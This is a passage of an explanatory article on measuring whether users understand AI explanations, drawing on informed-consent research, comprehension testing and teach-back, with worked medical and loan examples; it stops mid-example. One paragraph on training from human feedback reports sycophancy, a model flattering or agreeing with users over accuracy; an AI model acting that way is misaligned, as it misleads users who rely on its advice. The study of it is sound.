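# Testing whether users understand AI explanations rather than merely accept them

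## What agreement, recall and understanding each show

AI systems now explain many things to their users, from the side effects of a drug to the reasons for a loan decision. Researchers often judge these explanations by asking users whether they found them clear, or whether they trust the system more after reading them. Other methods, many of them from medicine, test whether people have understood information by asking them to do something with it. These methods distinguish agreeing with an explanation from understanding it, because either can happen without the other.

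A woman on warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks an AI assistant what she can take for a sore knee. The assistant recommends paracetamol and advises against ibuprofen, because taking ibuprofen with warfarin makes bleeding more likely. She replies "thanks, that makes sense" and buys paracetamol. This shows that she accepted the advice on that occasion. She may have understood that other anti-inflammatory painkillers carry the same danger, and so will also avoid the naproxen in her bathroom cupboard. Or she may have concluded that ibuprofen is bad for knees. Her reply and purchase would be the same in both cases, and the difference would show only when she had to choose a painkiller for something else, such as back pain.

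Acceptance means that a user agrees with, approves of or acts on what the AI said. Comprehension means that the user can use what it said correctly, and showing this requires a task. Recall is the ability to reproduce or recognise what the AI said. It is weaker than comprehension, since the woman could repeat "no ibuprofen" word for word and still take the naproxen. Self-rated understanding is the user's own report of how well they understood.

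Ma, Rajtmajer and colleagues (2026) point out that under most privacy policies, one click at the end of a long document counts as agreement. They take up a proposal from privacy law that the drafters of such terms should have to produce reliable evidence that people understand the important ones.

### Why medicine asks for more than a signature

Doctors and medical researchers ran into this problem long before chatbots, because in their work a yes changes what one person may do to another. Without consent, an operation can amount to battery. Writers on the subject usually list five conditions that make consent valid:

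- capacity: the person is able to make this decision, which clinicians judge by four abilities (understanding, appreciating, reasoning and expressing a choice);
- disclosure: the professional tells the person about the procedure, its risks and the alternatives;
- understanding: the person grasps that information;
- voluntariness: nobody coerces or manipulates the person into an answer;
- an expressed choice: the person makes the decision known, usually in speech or writing.

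Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, accept a list of this kind as a record of what institutions look for, but reject it as a definition of informed consent. A physician who already knows a procedure thoroughly could give informed consent to it without anyone disclosing anything. Their account centres on authorisation. A patient who merely submits to a doctor's orders assents to the treatment, as a child submits to a school principal's punishment, but gives no permission for it. Authorising an act means taking some responsibility for it and giving someone else the authority to carry it out, which Faden and Beauchamp hold requires substantial understanding.

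They separate authorisation from consent in the institutional sense, which is whatever satisfies the local rules. In their example, a nineteen-year-old agrees, after detailed discussions with the surgeons, to give her injured twin a kidney in a state where the age of consent to surgery is twenty-one. She has authorised the operation but has not legally consented to it. The opposite mismatch is more familiar, as when hospital staff talk of "consenting the patient" and mean getting a signature. Seely, Higgs and Nigh (2022), in *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, relay the same complaint from surgery, where a signed form doesn't guarantee that the patient understands it.

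A person giving permission must also understand what they are permitting. Millum and Bromwich (2021), in *Informed Consent*, imagine a patient who mishears a doctor's request to draw blood as a question about traffic on the highway, and says yes. He is competent and nobody has pressured him, but he has not agreed to have his blood drawn. They had argued for the same reason in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (2018) that consent requires understanding as well as competence and voluntariness.

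### How much understanding is enough

Philosophers disagree about how far that requirement goes. On what Millum and Bromwich call the standard view, consent is valid only if the person understands everything the professional has a duty to disclose. The major codes of research ethics tend to support this view. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, a response to Nazi experiments on prisoners, calls for "sufficient knowledge and comprehension", and under current international guidelines researchers should ensure that participants have adequately understood the information they are given.

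Much medical research seems to fall short of that standard. Millum and Bromwich cite a study of American cancer patients in clinical trials, 29% of whom wrongly agreed that the treatment being studied was already proven to be the best for their type of cancer. Another 40% were unsure, and 64% failed to identify that joining the trial carried risks beyond those of standard treatment. Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, argues that if people must understand what professionals disclose to them, malpractice is widespread. He adds that if no feasible reform would produce that understanding, requiring it would rule out valuable therapy and research.

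Sreenivasan (2007), in *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?*, concludes that consent can be perfectly valid even when the participant has not comprehended the required disclosures. Sreenivasan argues that requiring comprehension confuses an ethical aspiration with a minimum standard and makes investigators solely responsible for whether participants comprehend. The requirement would also shut down many otherwise ethical studies, because participants so often have the "therapeutic misconception", believing that a trial is meant to serve their own medical good when its aim is scientific knowledge.

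Millum and Bromwich reach a similar conclusion by comparing two cases. In the first, a researcher tells a participant that a drug has risks A and B and may have unknown risks, and the participant agrees. Nobody yet knows of risk C, and the consent looks valid. In the second, the researcher knows about risk C but does not disclose it, and the consent looks invalid. The participant understands the same facts in both cases, so something other than his understanding must have spoiled the consent. Millum and Bromwich attribute the problem to the researcher's control over what the participant gets to consider, which disclosure guards against. On their analysis, the participant must understand only that someone is asking for consent, how to give or refuse it, and what act the consent would permit. He does not have to understand the risks, though the researcher must still explain them in a form he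 can follow.

An account of consent built only on preventing fraud sets a low standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* raises the case of a patient who misunderstands a crucial risk after an excellent and honest explanation. Most people think the doctor should at least try again, but since there was no fraud, defenders of the account have to bring in some further duty to explain why. Practitioners also seem torn. Millum and Bromwich describe an expert panel that agreed on the facts people must understand before giving tissue or data to a biobank. The panel then learned that a third of potential participants did not understand every one, even after review and retesting. On several items, more than 30% of the experts were unwilling to turn such people away.

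This dispute matters less for AI explanations than it may appear to, because it is about when consent gives someone else permission to act. The woman on warfarin is instead about to act on the advice herself, probably more than once and with no professional in the room. Even if Millum and Bromwich are right about the minimum for consent, someone who meets it may still know too little to avoid the naproxen. Neither side assumes that a signature is evidence of what the signer understood, and Sreenivasan's argument depends on studies that tested understanding directly.

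### Accepting and understanding come apart

Once acceptance and comprehension are separate, a user can end up in any of four positions. The warfarin case supplies an example of each.

| | She understands the explanation | She does not understand it |
|---|---|---|
| **She accepts the advice** | She buys paracetamol and avoids naproxen for the same reason. | She buys paracetamol, then takes naproxen for her back because the assistant never mentioned it. |
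| **She rejects the advice** | She can say why ibuprofen is the riskier choice, but she has liver disease, which the assistant did not know about. She leaves both drugs on the shelf and rings her pharmacist. | She thinks the assistant told her to stop taking warfarin, dismisses it as dangerous nonsense and takes ibuprofen. |

An approval rating measures whether people accept an explanation, while a comprehension test measures whether they understand it. Someone who sees only the ratings will count the naproxen-taker as a satisfied user and the woman with liver disease as a failure.

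Yet the explanation worked for the woman with liver disease, because it showed her what the recommendation was based on and so let her see what it had left out. The same holds when the advice is plainly wrong. Suppose the assistant had said that ibuprofen is fine with warfarin as long as she takes it with food, because the only danger is an upset stomach. A reader who follows that reasoning and knows what warfarin does can see that it ignores bleeding. If she refuses the advice for that reason, her refusal is evidence that the explanation conveyed its grounds. Medical ethics calls this an *informed refusal*, which Faden and Beauchamp define by the same conditions as an informed consent, including understanding, except that the person declines to authorise. A refusal by itself proves no more than an acceptance does, since the woman who thought she had to stop her warfarin also refused.

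Unlike consent, a patient's refusal of treatment counts even when it is uninformed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doctors may not strap down a patient who refuses a safe and useful operation because of a simple misunderstanding. Similarly, users don't have to show that they understood an AI's advice before ignoring it. A comprehension test evaluates the explanation and has no bearing on the user's right to ignore the advice.

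The top right cell of the table is the most worrying case, especially when the advice is bad. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found in a user study that people who were unsure whether they could solve a problem themselves were the most likely to accept a wrong answer when it came with a succinct explanation.

### What there is to understand

The table doesn't specify what the woman understands. She might understand what the explanation says, which is that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people on warfarin. She might understand whether the advice is right and fits her own case, including her liver. Or she might understand how the assistant behaves in general, for instance that it answers the question it is asked and seldom asks about other illnesses. These are different kinds of understanding, and each needs its own test.

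Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) offer a useful way to keep them apart in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*. They propose describing understanding as a set of abilities, partly because researchers can observe abilities in a study. Three of their six clusters of abilities (recognising, assessing and predicting) closely match the distinctions in the warfarin case. Their running example is a system that ranks job applicants. A hiring manager recognises an output by correctly reading that the system has put an applicant called April in tenth place. The manager can then follow the system's recommendation without knowing anything else about it. Assessing means judging whether an output is inadequate, for example because the ranking treated April unfairly. Predicting means being able to tell in advance roughly where the system will place April, as a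 recruitment consultant might. Speith and colleagues stress that a person can notice a bad output without being able to foresee it.

Recall tests and teach-back check whether users know what an explanation says. In teach-back, users restate the information in their own words, and anything they missed is explained again. Both are normally scored against the explanation itself, so a user can get a perfect score for repeating advice that would put them in hospital. Testing whether users can tell if advice is right requires showing them both correct and incorrect answers and scoring their judgments against the truth. Recognising whether the advice fits their own situation is closer to what psychiatrists call appreciation, which interviews for assessing decision-making capacity already cover. To test whether people understand the AI's general behaviour, researchers usually show them new inputs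 and ask them to predict the outputs. This tests what researchers call simulatability.

### Why asking people whether they understood does not settle it

Testing is necessary because people cannot reliably report how much they have understood. O' Sullivan, Feeney and colleagues (2021), in *An evaluation of the process of informed consent*, surveyed 169 people who had taken part in medical research in Ireland or the UK. About 94% were satisfied or very satisfied with the consent process, and 73% said they had understood the study well or very well. Of the 115 research staff in a parallel survey, 56% were concerned about whether participants had understood complex information. Neither survey tested understanding, so the figures don't show whether the participants' confidence or the staff's concern was justified. Seely and colleagues describe a study that did check how well patients understood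 the instructions they received on leaving hospital. Most had an unsatisfactory grasp of at least one part of the instructions, and most of those patients were unaware of it.

Psychologists explain part of this gap by the *illusion of explanatory depth*, which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described in 2002. People believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 items such as zippers and can openers. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how each one works. They then answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Their ratings were lower after they tried to explain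 the items than before. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as capital cities.

Some of the drop may instead come from people misreading the question. *How does this work?* can mean "how do I use it?", and *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may rate their grasp of what a device does, or of how to operate it, when the experimenter is asking about its inner parts. The practical lesson for testing AI explanations is much the same, since a rating does not show which of those questions the user was answering.

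In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the illusion in users of AI explanations, before chatbots were in wide use. They showed people without technical training a model's predictions of whether borrowers would default, with shading that marked how much each fact about a borrower had pushed the prediction up or down. Forty people took part in moderated sessions and 107 more online. Participants felt they understood the model less well after the researchers tested them on it. Each explanation covered a single loan, and users had to build a picture of the whole model from a handful of cases.

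A chatbot may worsen the illusion of understanding because users can always ask it questions. *Empowering Patient Autonomy* (Allen, Levy and Wilkinson, 2025) cites findings from cognitive science that people often rate their own understanding of a concept higher when they believe that experts understand it and that they can access that expertise. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* makes the plausible prediction that such illusions will grow as information becomes easier to get. Yet studies still rely on users' ratings. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model raised users' perceived understanding of AI decisions and their perceived trust, and that the increase in perceived understanding partly accounted for the increase in trust. Neither measure shows whether users could have answered a question about those decisions.

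Ratings also shape the assistants. In training from human feedback, a developer collects several answers from a model and has people rate them or pick the better one. The developer typically fits a second model to predict those judgements, then adjusts the assistant so that its answers earn higher predicted scores. These scores are an approval reward, because they are based on what people liked. One known hazard is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, which researchers have measured in experiments. Raters are also poorly placed to judge quality directly. Bertina and Shakeri (2026), in *Irresponsible Counselors*, draw on research suggesting that people who cannot judge algorithmic advice on its merits rely on surface cues such as fluent language and a confident tone. A rater can prefer an answer without having understood it, and the approval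 reward is then the same whether the woman leaves the naproxen in the cupboard or takes it.

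## Writing questions that test recall and comprehension

A short written test can distinguish the woman who avoids naproxen from the one who takes it, as long as one question asks about a drug the assistant did not name. Researchers have long written such tests for people who agree to join medical studies, and the method also works for AI explanations.

### Start from the decision

The first step is to list what the user needs to know to make the decision. In medical research, much of this list comes from regulations that set out what researchers must tell participants. Most AI explanations have no such rules, so the test writer has to work backwards from the user's decision. For each statement in the explanation, the writer can ask what the user would do differently if she got it wrong. The woman on warfarin would come to little harm if she forgot a brand name for paracetamol, but she could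 end up bleeding if she thought the warning covered only ibuprofen.

Minnies, Hawkridge and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluation of the quality of informed consent in a vaccine field trial*, tested 192 mothers in rural South Africa who had just agreed to let researchers take blood from their babies for a study of protection against tuberculosis. Nine recall questions covered facts, almost any of which could change a mother's decision to consent: why she was at the clinic, what the study was for, what staff would do to the baby, how long it would take, the most common risk, the benefits, what would happen if she withdrew, how the researchers would keep the baby's details private, and what they would do with the stored blood.

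### Ask about each point twice

Each point on the list needs a recall item and an application item. The recall questions in the South African study had three possible answers, one of which matched the consent document exactly, so a mother could answer correctly by recognising the phrase. When asked the study's purpose, 80.6% of the mothers correctly chose testing the baby's blood for protection against tuberculosis, and 18.3% chose testing it for tuberculosis.

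An application item describes a new situation and asks what follows. Minnies and colleagues also gave the mothers eight true-or-false statements as a separate measure of understanding. Three were about what to do if the blood test left a bruise. Most mothers (87.5%) knew they need not call the police, but only 68.2% knew they should speak to the nurse at the clinic. For the woman on warfarin, the recall item might be "Which painkiller did the assistant advise against?" The application item might be "Your back hurts, and the only painkiller in the house is naproxen. What do you do?"

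An application item should be a held-out question, one that the explainer did not see in advance and whose answer the explanation does not state. The reader must still be able to work out the answer from the explanation. If the assistant never mentioned that ibuprofen belongs to a family of drugs with the same danger, a question about naproxen tests what the reader already knew about drugs. A wrong answer would then help identify what the explanation left out, but it would be little evidence of how well the reader read it.

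The answer key is what the AI said, even if the AI was wrong, because these questions test whether users understood the explanation.

Tests should score recall and understanding separately. The South African mothers' median scores were 66.7% for recall and 75% for understanding, and the correlation between the two scores was only 0.37 (where 1 would mean that they ranked the mothers identically). Of the 29 mothers in the two lowest bands for recall, 15 were in the top band for understanding. Mothers who had completed Grade 7 had about five times the odds of scoring 75% or more on recall, but schooling was not associated with high scores for understanding. A recall test alone might therefore have underrated the mothers with less education.

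However, the understanding items had flaws. One was the statement that the mother would take part again if she had the choice, and Minnies and colleagues counted "true" as the correct answer. That measures acceptance, and 90.6% of the mothers scored a point for it. Another was about whether the mother had enrolled to receive a hamper of toiletries, but a mother who did may still have understood the study. The higher median also doesn't prove that understanding was better than recall, since guessing earns about a third of the marks on questions with three answers and about half on true-or-false questions.

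### Make constant agreement fail

Some people tend to agree with any statement they are shown. They would get full marks on a test made up entirely of true statements, so some statements should be false. The Quality of Informed Consent questionnaire (QuIC) includes this safeguard. Steven Joffe and colleagues published the original version in the United States in 2001 for people in cancer trials. Part A tests participants' knowledge of the trial, and in Part B they rate their own understanding.

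Shiono, Zheng and colleagues (2014), in *Participants’ understanding of a randomized controlled trial (RCT) through informed consent procedures*, adapted QuIC for J-START, a Japanese trial of whether adding ultrasound to mammography improves breast cancer screening for women in their forties. They removed four statements that apply only to early drug trials, which left 16 in Part A. Women could agree with each statement, disagree or say they were unsure. A correct answer earned 100 points, "unsure" earned 50 and a wrong answer earned 0, and each woman's score was her average. In Part B, women rated their understanding of 14 items on a five-level scale from "did not understand" (0 points) to "understood very well" (100 points).

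Four of the 16 statements in Part A were reversed, so that the correct response was to disagree:

- all the tests in the trial are standard (14.6% correctly disagreed);
- the trial carries no risks or discomforts beyond those of ordinary screening (14.1%);
- the doctors offered no alternative to the trial (87.8%);
- a participant must stay in the trial even if she later wants to leave (60.1%).

Four reversed statements out of sixteen were too few. A woman who agreed with everything would have scored 75, earning 100 points on each of twelve statements and nothing on the other four. The actual average was 78.2. Many participants rejected the statement about alternatives, so they weren't simply agreeing, but the total score cannot show how much they knew. If half the statements had been reversed, constant agreement would have scored 50, the same as ticking "unsure" throughout. The South African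 statements had this balance, with four true and four false.

Reversed statements also need careful wording. To get the risk item right, a woman had to disagree that the trial "does not carry any additional risks", a double negative that is easy to misread. When 21 women completed the questionnaire twice, two weeks apart, their answers about risk were the least consistent. A plain false statement, such as "the trial has the same risks as ordinary screening", would test the same knowledge with less chance of misreading.

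### Set the scoring

Giving half marks for "unsure" is sensible because someone with no idea who guesses between "agree" and "disagree" will average 50 points, the same as she would get for answering "unsure". An "unsure" answer also scores higher than a confident mistake, which suits advice from an AI, because a user who knows she is unsure can still ask someone.

But averages can hide how few people got an item right. Only 14.1% of the J-START women answered the risk statement correctly, but another 35.6% were unsure, so the average score on that item was about 32. It is safer to report the percentages of right, wrong and unsure answers for each item, as Shiono and colleagues did, and to treat the total as a summary. Setting a pass mark is a separate study design decision.

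### Choose when to test

The South African mothers answered within an hour of giving consent, so their scores measure what they took away from the conversation but not what they would remember a month later. The Japanese women had two weeks to return their questionnaires and could have looked up the answers in the trial booklet. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013), a review of 54 attempts to improve consent, counted any test within a week as a test of immediate knowledge.

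The test conditions should reflect when and where the user will need the information. Someone replying to a letter from a bank will have the letter to hand, so she can take the test with the explanation in view. Someone taking warfarin may need what she learned weeks later, when she no longer has the explanation in front of her, so her test should come after a delay and without the text. If she would act without asking the assistant again, she should also take the test without its help. Repeating the questions and correcting the answers makes the test a way of teaching, which is the idea behind teach-back.

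### How much people have understood

Studies of informed consent have often found poor understanding. Nishimura and colleagues cite an earlier review of studies from 1961 to 2006, in which 54% of patients and participants adequately understood the aim of the study they had joined. Half understood the risks, and half understood randomisation, the use of chance to decide who receives which treatment. Only 47% understood that taking part was voluntary, and 44% that they could withdraw. In the trials that Nishimura and colleagues pooled, rewritten consent forms and longer discussions raised comprehension scores on average, so part of the problem lay in how researchers explained the studies.

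Understanding was more uneven in later studies, where people understood what was going to happen better than what they stood to gain from it. In J-START, 92.6% of the women knew they were joining a clinical trial and 85.1% knew that chance would decide which examination they had. But only 34.6% knew they might get no direct medical benefit, and 33.0% knew the form stated who would pay if the trial harmed them. In South Africa, 65.1% of the mothers knew they could withdraw without losing anything. Only 36.7% knew the study offered no immediate benefit, and 51.3% believed it would protect their babies against tuberculosis.

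Tănase, Cosoroabă and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Informed Consent*, report a much higher figure from Romania. They gave 275 adults an online description of a minor diagnostic procedure and eight multiple-choice questions, and the average score was 6.81. This is weak evidence that understanding has improved, because most participants had university degrees, none was facing the procedure, and the researchers had not measured how hard the questions were. In the trials that Nishimura and colleagues reviewed, average scores in the comparison groups ranged from 17% to 91%, depending on the test as well as the people. A comprehension score therefore means little without the questions, and the safest comparisons are between groups that answered the same ones.

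### Whether a rating can replace the test

Asking people how well they understood is easier than writing a test, and averages can make it seem like a safe substitute. The Romanian participants scored 85% on the test and rated their understanding at 4.22 out of 5, and the J-START women averaged 78.2 on Part A and 82.2 on Part B.

The agreement between self-rated and tested understanding is much weaker for individuals. In Romania, the correlation was 0.35, so ratings accounted for only about an eighth of the variation in how people ranked on the test. Acceptance was even less closely related to tested understanding, which was about the same among those who would sign the consent form, those who would not and those who said it depended.

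Ratings can also miss a gap in understanding of a specific topic. In J-START, 78.2% of the women felt that they understood the risks, but only 14.1% answered the risk statement correctly, though the statement's awkward wording probably exaggerates the difference. The ratings did reflect a real weakness on the question of who would pay for an injury, which only 44.7% felt that they understood. The women's ratings of different topics were much more strongly correlated than their knowledge of those topics, perhaps because a general sense of having followed the explanation influenced every rating.

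In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, perceived understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale. The 128 participants rated their agreement with a single statement, "I understand how the model works". The researchers leave tests of objective comprehension to future work and acknowledge that logical-sounding text may have created an illusion of understanding.

Two details of the experiment make that possibility hard to dismiss. Participants had several more paragraphs to read when a chart came with an AI-written explanation, but they spent only about 5% longer on it, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the text also promoted the tools it was explaining, which gave participants a reason to trust the tools but didn't help them read the output. For example, a heatmap of a suspect circuit board came with the statement that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects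 from 82% to 93%.

### Questions written from each user's own code

Ratings came closer to test scores in a study of programmers. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web version of a game resembling tic-tac-toe. Some worked with a coding agent, an AI that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Nobody told the students there would be a test.

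Every student's program was different, so no fixed questionnaire would have worked. The researchers had a language model write twelve questions from each student's own code, which the students answered from memory except for the snippets in the questions. Six were recall questions, in which students picked out the functions and other elements that existed in their code, or chose which of two equivalent snippets was theirs. The other six were about reasoning, and for these the researchers wrote templates that the model filled in. One template described a line of the page that displays whose turn it is, which the program finds by its label. If someone changed the label on the page and nothing else, what would happen? (The line would never update.)

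Questions written by a model need checking, and this study used two checks worth copying. The researchers compared samples of the questions with the code to make sure the answer key was right. They also had two students answer twelve recall questions without seeing the code. The students got 38% right, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the wording of the options had not given the answers away. Anyone testing an AI explanation can likewise try the questions on a few people who have not read it.

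Students who used the agent built more accurate games but did worse on most of the questions:

| What the question tested | Coding agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Picking out names and elements in the code | 70% | 79% |
| Recognising their own snippet | 59% | 96% |
| Knowing what a piece of code is for | 63% | 86% |
| Predicting the effect of a change | 74% | 75% |

The paper's subtitle states that coding agents "harm understanding", but the evidence is stronger for some kinds of understanding than for others. The groups differed most in recognising a snippet, which is easier for someone who typed it. They did equally well at predicting the effect of a change, the closest task here to an application item. Balepur and colleagues suggest that those questions may have been too easy, or that agent users still understood how their websites behaved. The groups also did about equally well when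 the students later had to extend their programs without the agent. The researchers' analysis suggests that agent users' better starting code offset their weaker understanding of it.

The students' ratings of their own understanding accounted for about a third of the variation in their scores, well above the Romanian figure. They had just spent up to 50 minutes on the code, and they knew whether they had written it or merely approved it. Some of the association may also come from combining two groups that differed in both ratings and scores. Even so, the students who used the agent preferred it while recognising that they understood their code less well. Ratings can therefore be informative, but how informative they are varies by setting and has to be tested.

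### Test what the explanation leaves out

A user can understand every sentence of an explanation and still draw a conclusion that it does not support. To catch this, a test needs questions that users cannot answer from the explanation, with "cannot tell from the explanation" among the options.

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues gave 200 people in the UK four kinds of explanation for a model's predictions of disease risk. One kind listed particular lower values for blood glucose and body mass index at which the model would have put the patient at low risk. This does not establish that these two measurements mattered most to the prediction, although readers could easily infer that it does. For each explanation, participants judged two statements, only one of which could be confirmed or ruled out from the explanation.

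When an explanation gave enough information to judge a statement, participants were right 85% of the time with a map of how the prediction changed with two measurements, 68% with a bar chart of which measurements mattered most, 53% with the "had your glucose been lower" explanation, and 50% with a description of the model itself. When the explanation didn't give enough information, they did best with the "had your glucose been lower" explanation, at 39%. People who read too much into an explanation were more confident than those who recognised its limits.

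The results only partly support the researchers' conclusion that explanations which are easy to understand are also easier to misread. People overinterpreted the map and the bar chart more often than the explanation about lower glucose, but they overinterpreted the description of the model about as often as the map and chart, even though it was among the hardest to understand. The evidence is firmer that people who scored high on questions about what the explanations stated did about as badly on questions about their limits as people who scored low. Chromik and colleagues had seen a related mistake with their loan explanations, when users treated the reasons for one borrower's prediction as a guide to how the model judged everybody.

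In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) then tried to correct such mistakes. They told 316 people about an AI system that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Some participants saw a bar chart of how much each fact about an applicant had raised or lowered the score. Others saw curves showing how the score would change if one fact changed and the rest stayed the same. The bar chart shows that a fact lowered the score, but not whether increasing its value would raise the score. In earlier interviews, one participant saw the negative bars and reasoned that "we need to increase them".

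A third of the participants had only the explanation. Another third could also question a chatbot that told them when the explanation did not contain the answer. The rest used the full Explanation Navigator, which told them this and then showed them a different explanation that did contain the answer. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. Four of the questions could be answered from the explanation, and the correct response to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation".

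Participants with only the explanation recognised 28.7% of the unanswerable questions about the bar chart and 16.4% of those about the curves. Being told about the limits raised these figures to 49.7% and 34.3%, and the full Navigator raised them to 65.7% and 60.6%. Participants' ratings of how easy the explanations were to understand did not change significantly. In the bar chart group, those told only about the limits understood the explanation better but rated it as less detailed, so relying on that rating could have led a designer to remove a helpful feature.

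Questions that have answers must be scored separately from those where "cannot tell" is correct. A participant who ticked "cannot tell" every time would have got 60% overall without understanding anything. The Navigator group had not just learned to do that, because they also did better on the questions that had answers, rising from 67.6% to 80.4% for the bar chart. Offering "I'm not sure" as a separate option also helps. "Cannot tell from the explanation" is a claim about the explanation, but without the other option a confused user may tick it and earn a mark.

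### Six questions about a refused loan

Suppose that Priya and Tom have each asked a bank for £6,000 over three years. Their circumstances are the same, and the bank's AI assistant sends them the same explanation:

> Your existing debt repayments take up 45% of your monthly income. Our limit is 35%, so we refused your application at this first check. We look at credit history only if an application passes this check, so the two card payments you missed last year did not affect our decision.

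The applicant now has to decide what to do, and three points matter. First, the level of their existing repayments caused the refusal, so they would have to change that. Second, the missed payments did not cause it, so waiting for them to get older will not be enough. Third, there is another check after this one, so meeting the limit may not get them the loan. Each point has a recall item and an application item, and the possible answers are "true", "false", "cannot tell from the explanation" and "I'm not sure".

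| Statement | Type | Right answer | Priya | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The bank refused because my existing debt repayments take up too much of my income. | Recall | True | True | True |
| 2. If I ask for the same amount over five years instead of three, I will pass the first check. | Application | False | False | True ✗ |
| 3. My missed card payments were part of the reason for the refusal. | Recall | False | False | False |
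| 4. If I apply again in two years, with the same income, repayments and limit, I will fail the first check again. | Application | True | True | False ✗ |
| 5. The bank looks at every applicant's credit history. | Recall | False | False | False |
| 6. If I pay off my car loan and my repayments fall to 30% of my income, the bank will lend me the money. | Application | Cannot tell | True ✗ | True ✗ |

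Priya and Tom both rate their understanding at 4 out of 5 and get all three recall items right. Priya also gets two of the application items right, for a total of five, while Tom gets none, for a total of three. He can repeat that the problem is his existing repayments, but he is about to apply for a longer loan, which would leave those repayments unchanged.

Answering "true" to everything would earn only two marks. Someone guessing at random among the three substantive answers would score five or more about 2% of the time and three or more about 32% of the time. So Priya's total is unlikely to be luck, but Tom's total, considered alone, could be. Six items are enough to show what an individual has probably missed, but comparing two explanations fairly requires more items or many more people.

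Item 6 may be the most useful result for the bank. Priya and Tom both got it wrong, and Priya could spend her savings paying off the car loan and still be refused because of the missed payments. Since one of them read carefully and the other did not, the problem is more likely to be in the explanation than in how they read it. The assistant could add that passing the first check does not guarantee a loan. Item 6 would then mostly test recall, so the bank would need a new question to test whether customers could apply the point.

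## Running a teach-back

The written test showed what Priya and Tom had misunderstood, but only after the bank had finished explaining. In a teach-back, the user restates the explanation, which reveals mistakes while the explainer can still correct them.

### Why "Do you understand?" fails

People who say yes when asked "Do you understand?" may have understood, may be too embarrassed to say no, or may be sincerely mistaken. In the Institute of Medicine's *Informed Consent and Health Literacy* (2015), the geriatrician Rebecca Sudore describes a sincere mistake. Seriously ill patients in the United States can fill in a form that tells doctors which life-sustaining treatments to give them, and one of the options is "limited additional interventions". When Sudore asked a patient what ticking that box would mean, the patient replied, "I only want to be on machines for a few days." But the option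 rules out intubation, in which a breathing tube connects the patient to a ventilator, so doctors following the form would not have done what the patient expected. If Sudore had only asked whether the patient understood the form, the patient could easily have said yes.

Asking "Do you have any questions?" has a similar weakness, because people cannot ask about a mistake they don't know they have made. *The “teach-back” method improves surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* (Seely, Higgs and colleagues, 2022) presents two scripted endings for a role-played discussion of gallbladder surgery. In the ordinary ending, the surgeon asks what questions the patient has, answers them and asks for consent. In the teach-back ending, the surgeon says "I want to make sure I explained this to you well" and asks the patient to describe the risks, benefits and alternatives in their own words.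 The surgeon then corrects specific points and checks again.

In their review of the method, Seely and colleagues call that opening line a framing statement. It makes clear that the surgeon is checking the explanation and not the patient's intelligence, so an incomplete answer may be less embarrassing.

Professionals can also be wrong about how often they check understanding. The same review cites a study of hospital residents (doctors in training) who believed they used teach-back 60% of the time but used it 2.5% of the time. After training, they used it 53% of the time. Anyone studying teach-back needs recordings or transcripts, because the explainer's own account is unreliable.

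### The steps

Before the conversation, the explainer lists the points the user has to get right, working backwards from the decision, as for a written test. Sudore criticizes teach-back for usually starting with medical information before anyone has asked what matters to the patient. One patient in a focus group wanted to know "how weak will I be?" after treatment, and whether getting out of bed to take a bath would be possible. It is worth asking users what they most want to know and adding that to the list.

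The conversation then goes as follows:

1. Explain a small part of the information, covering no more than three or four points.
2. Ask the user to restate it in their own words, and say that this is a check on the explanation. If they will have to act from memory later, hide the text first.
3. Compare the restatement with the list before giving any hints. Mark each point as right, partly right, missing or wrong.
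4. Explain again whatever was not right, using different words or an example.
5. Ask for another restatement. Continue until every point is right or the user has had an agreed number of attempts.
6. Record the first attempt separately from the last, along with the number of attempts.

The parts should be small because repeating back a long explanation also tests memory. With the gallbladder script, patients must explain the risks, benefits and alternatives all at once, and a patient who leaves out the alternatives may have understood them and then forgotten them.

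The limit on attempts keeps the teach-back from repeating endlessly. *The advance care planning PREPARE study among older Veterans*, the protocol for a trial about planning future medical care, allows three attempts and excludes anyone who has not succeeded by then. An AI assistant has no reason to exclude a user this way, since the user is not consenting to anything. After the last attempt, it can say which point is still unclear and suggest asking a pharmacist or another suitable person.

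The first attempt measures how well the explanation worked on its own, and the last measures how well the whole conversation worked. If the explainer keeps going until everyone succeeds, final scores will be nearly perfect for both clear and confusing explanations, and only the first attempts and the number of rounds will distinguish them.

A user who understands an explanation may still restate it poorly. Sudore describes intensive care patients who seemed delirious to staff but could hold a lucid conversation once a portable amplifier helped them hear. In a text chat, users might struggle with typing or with writing in a second language, so they should be able to answer by voice or in their own language.

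### Marking a fluent mistake

Suppose that Daniel asks an AI assistant how to use the two inhalers his doctor has prescribed for asthma. The assistant replies:

> Use the brown inhaler every morning and evening, even when you feel well. It reduces swelling in your airways, but it takes days or weeks to work and the benefit wears off if you stop. Use the blue inhaler when you are wheezy, because it opens your airways within minutes. If you need the blue one three or more times a week, see your doctor or asthma nurse.

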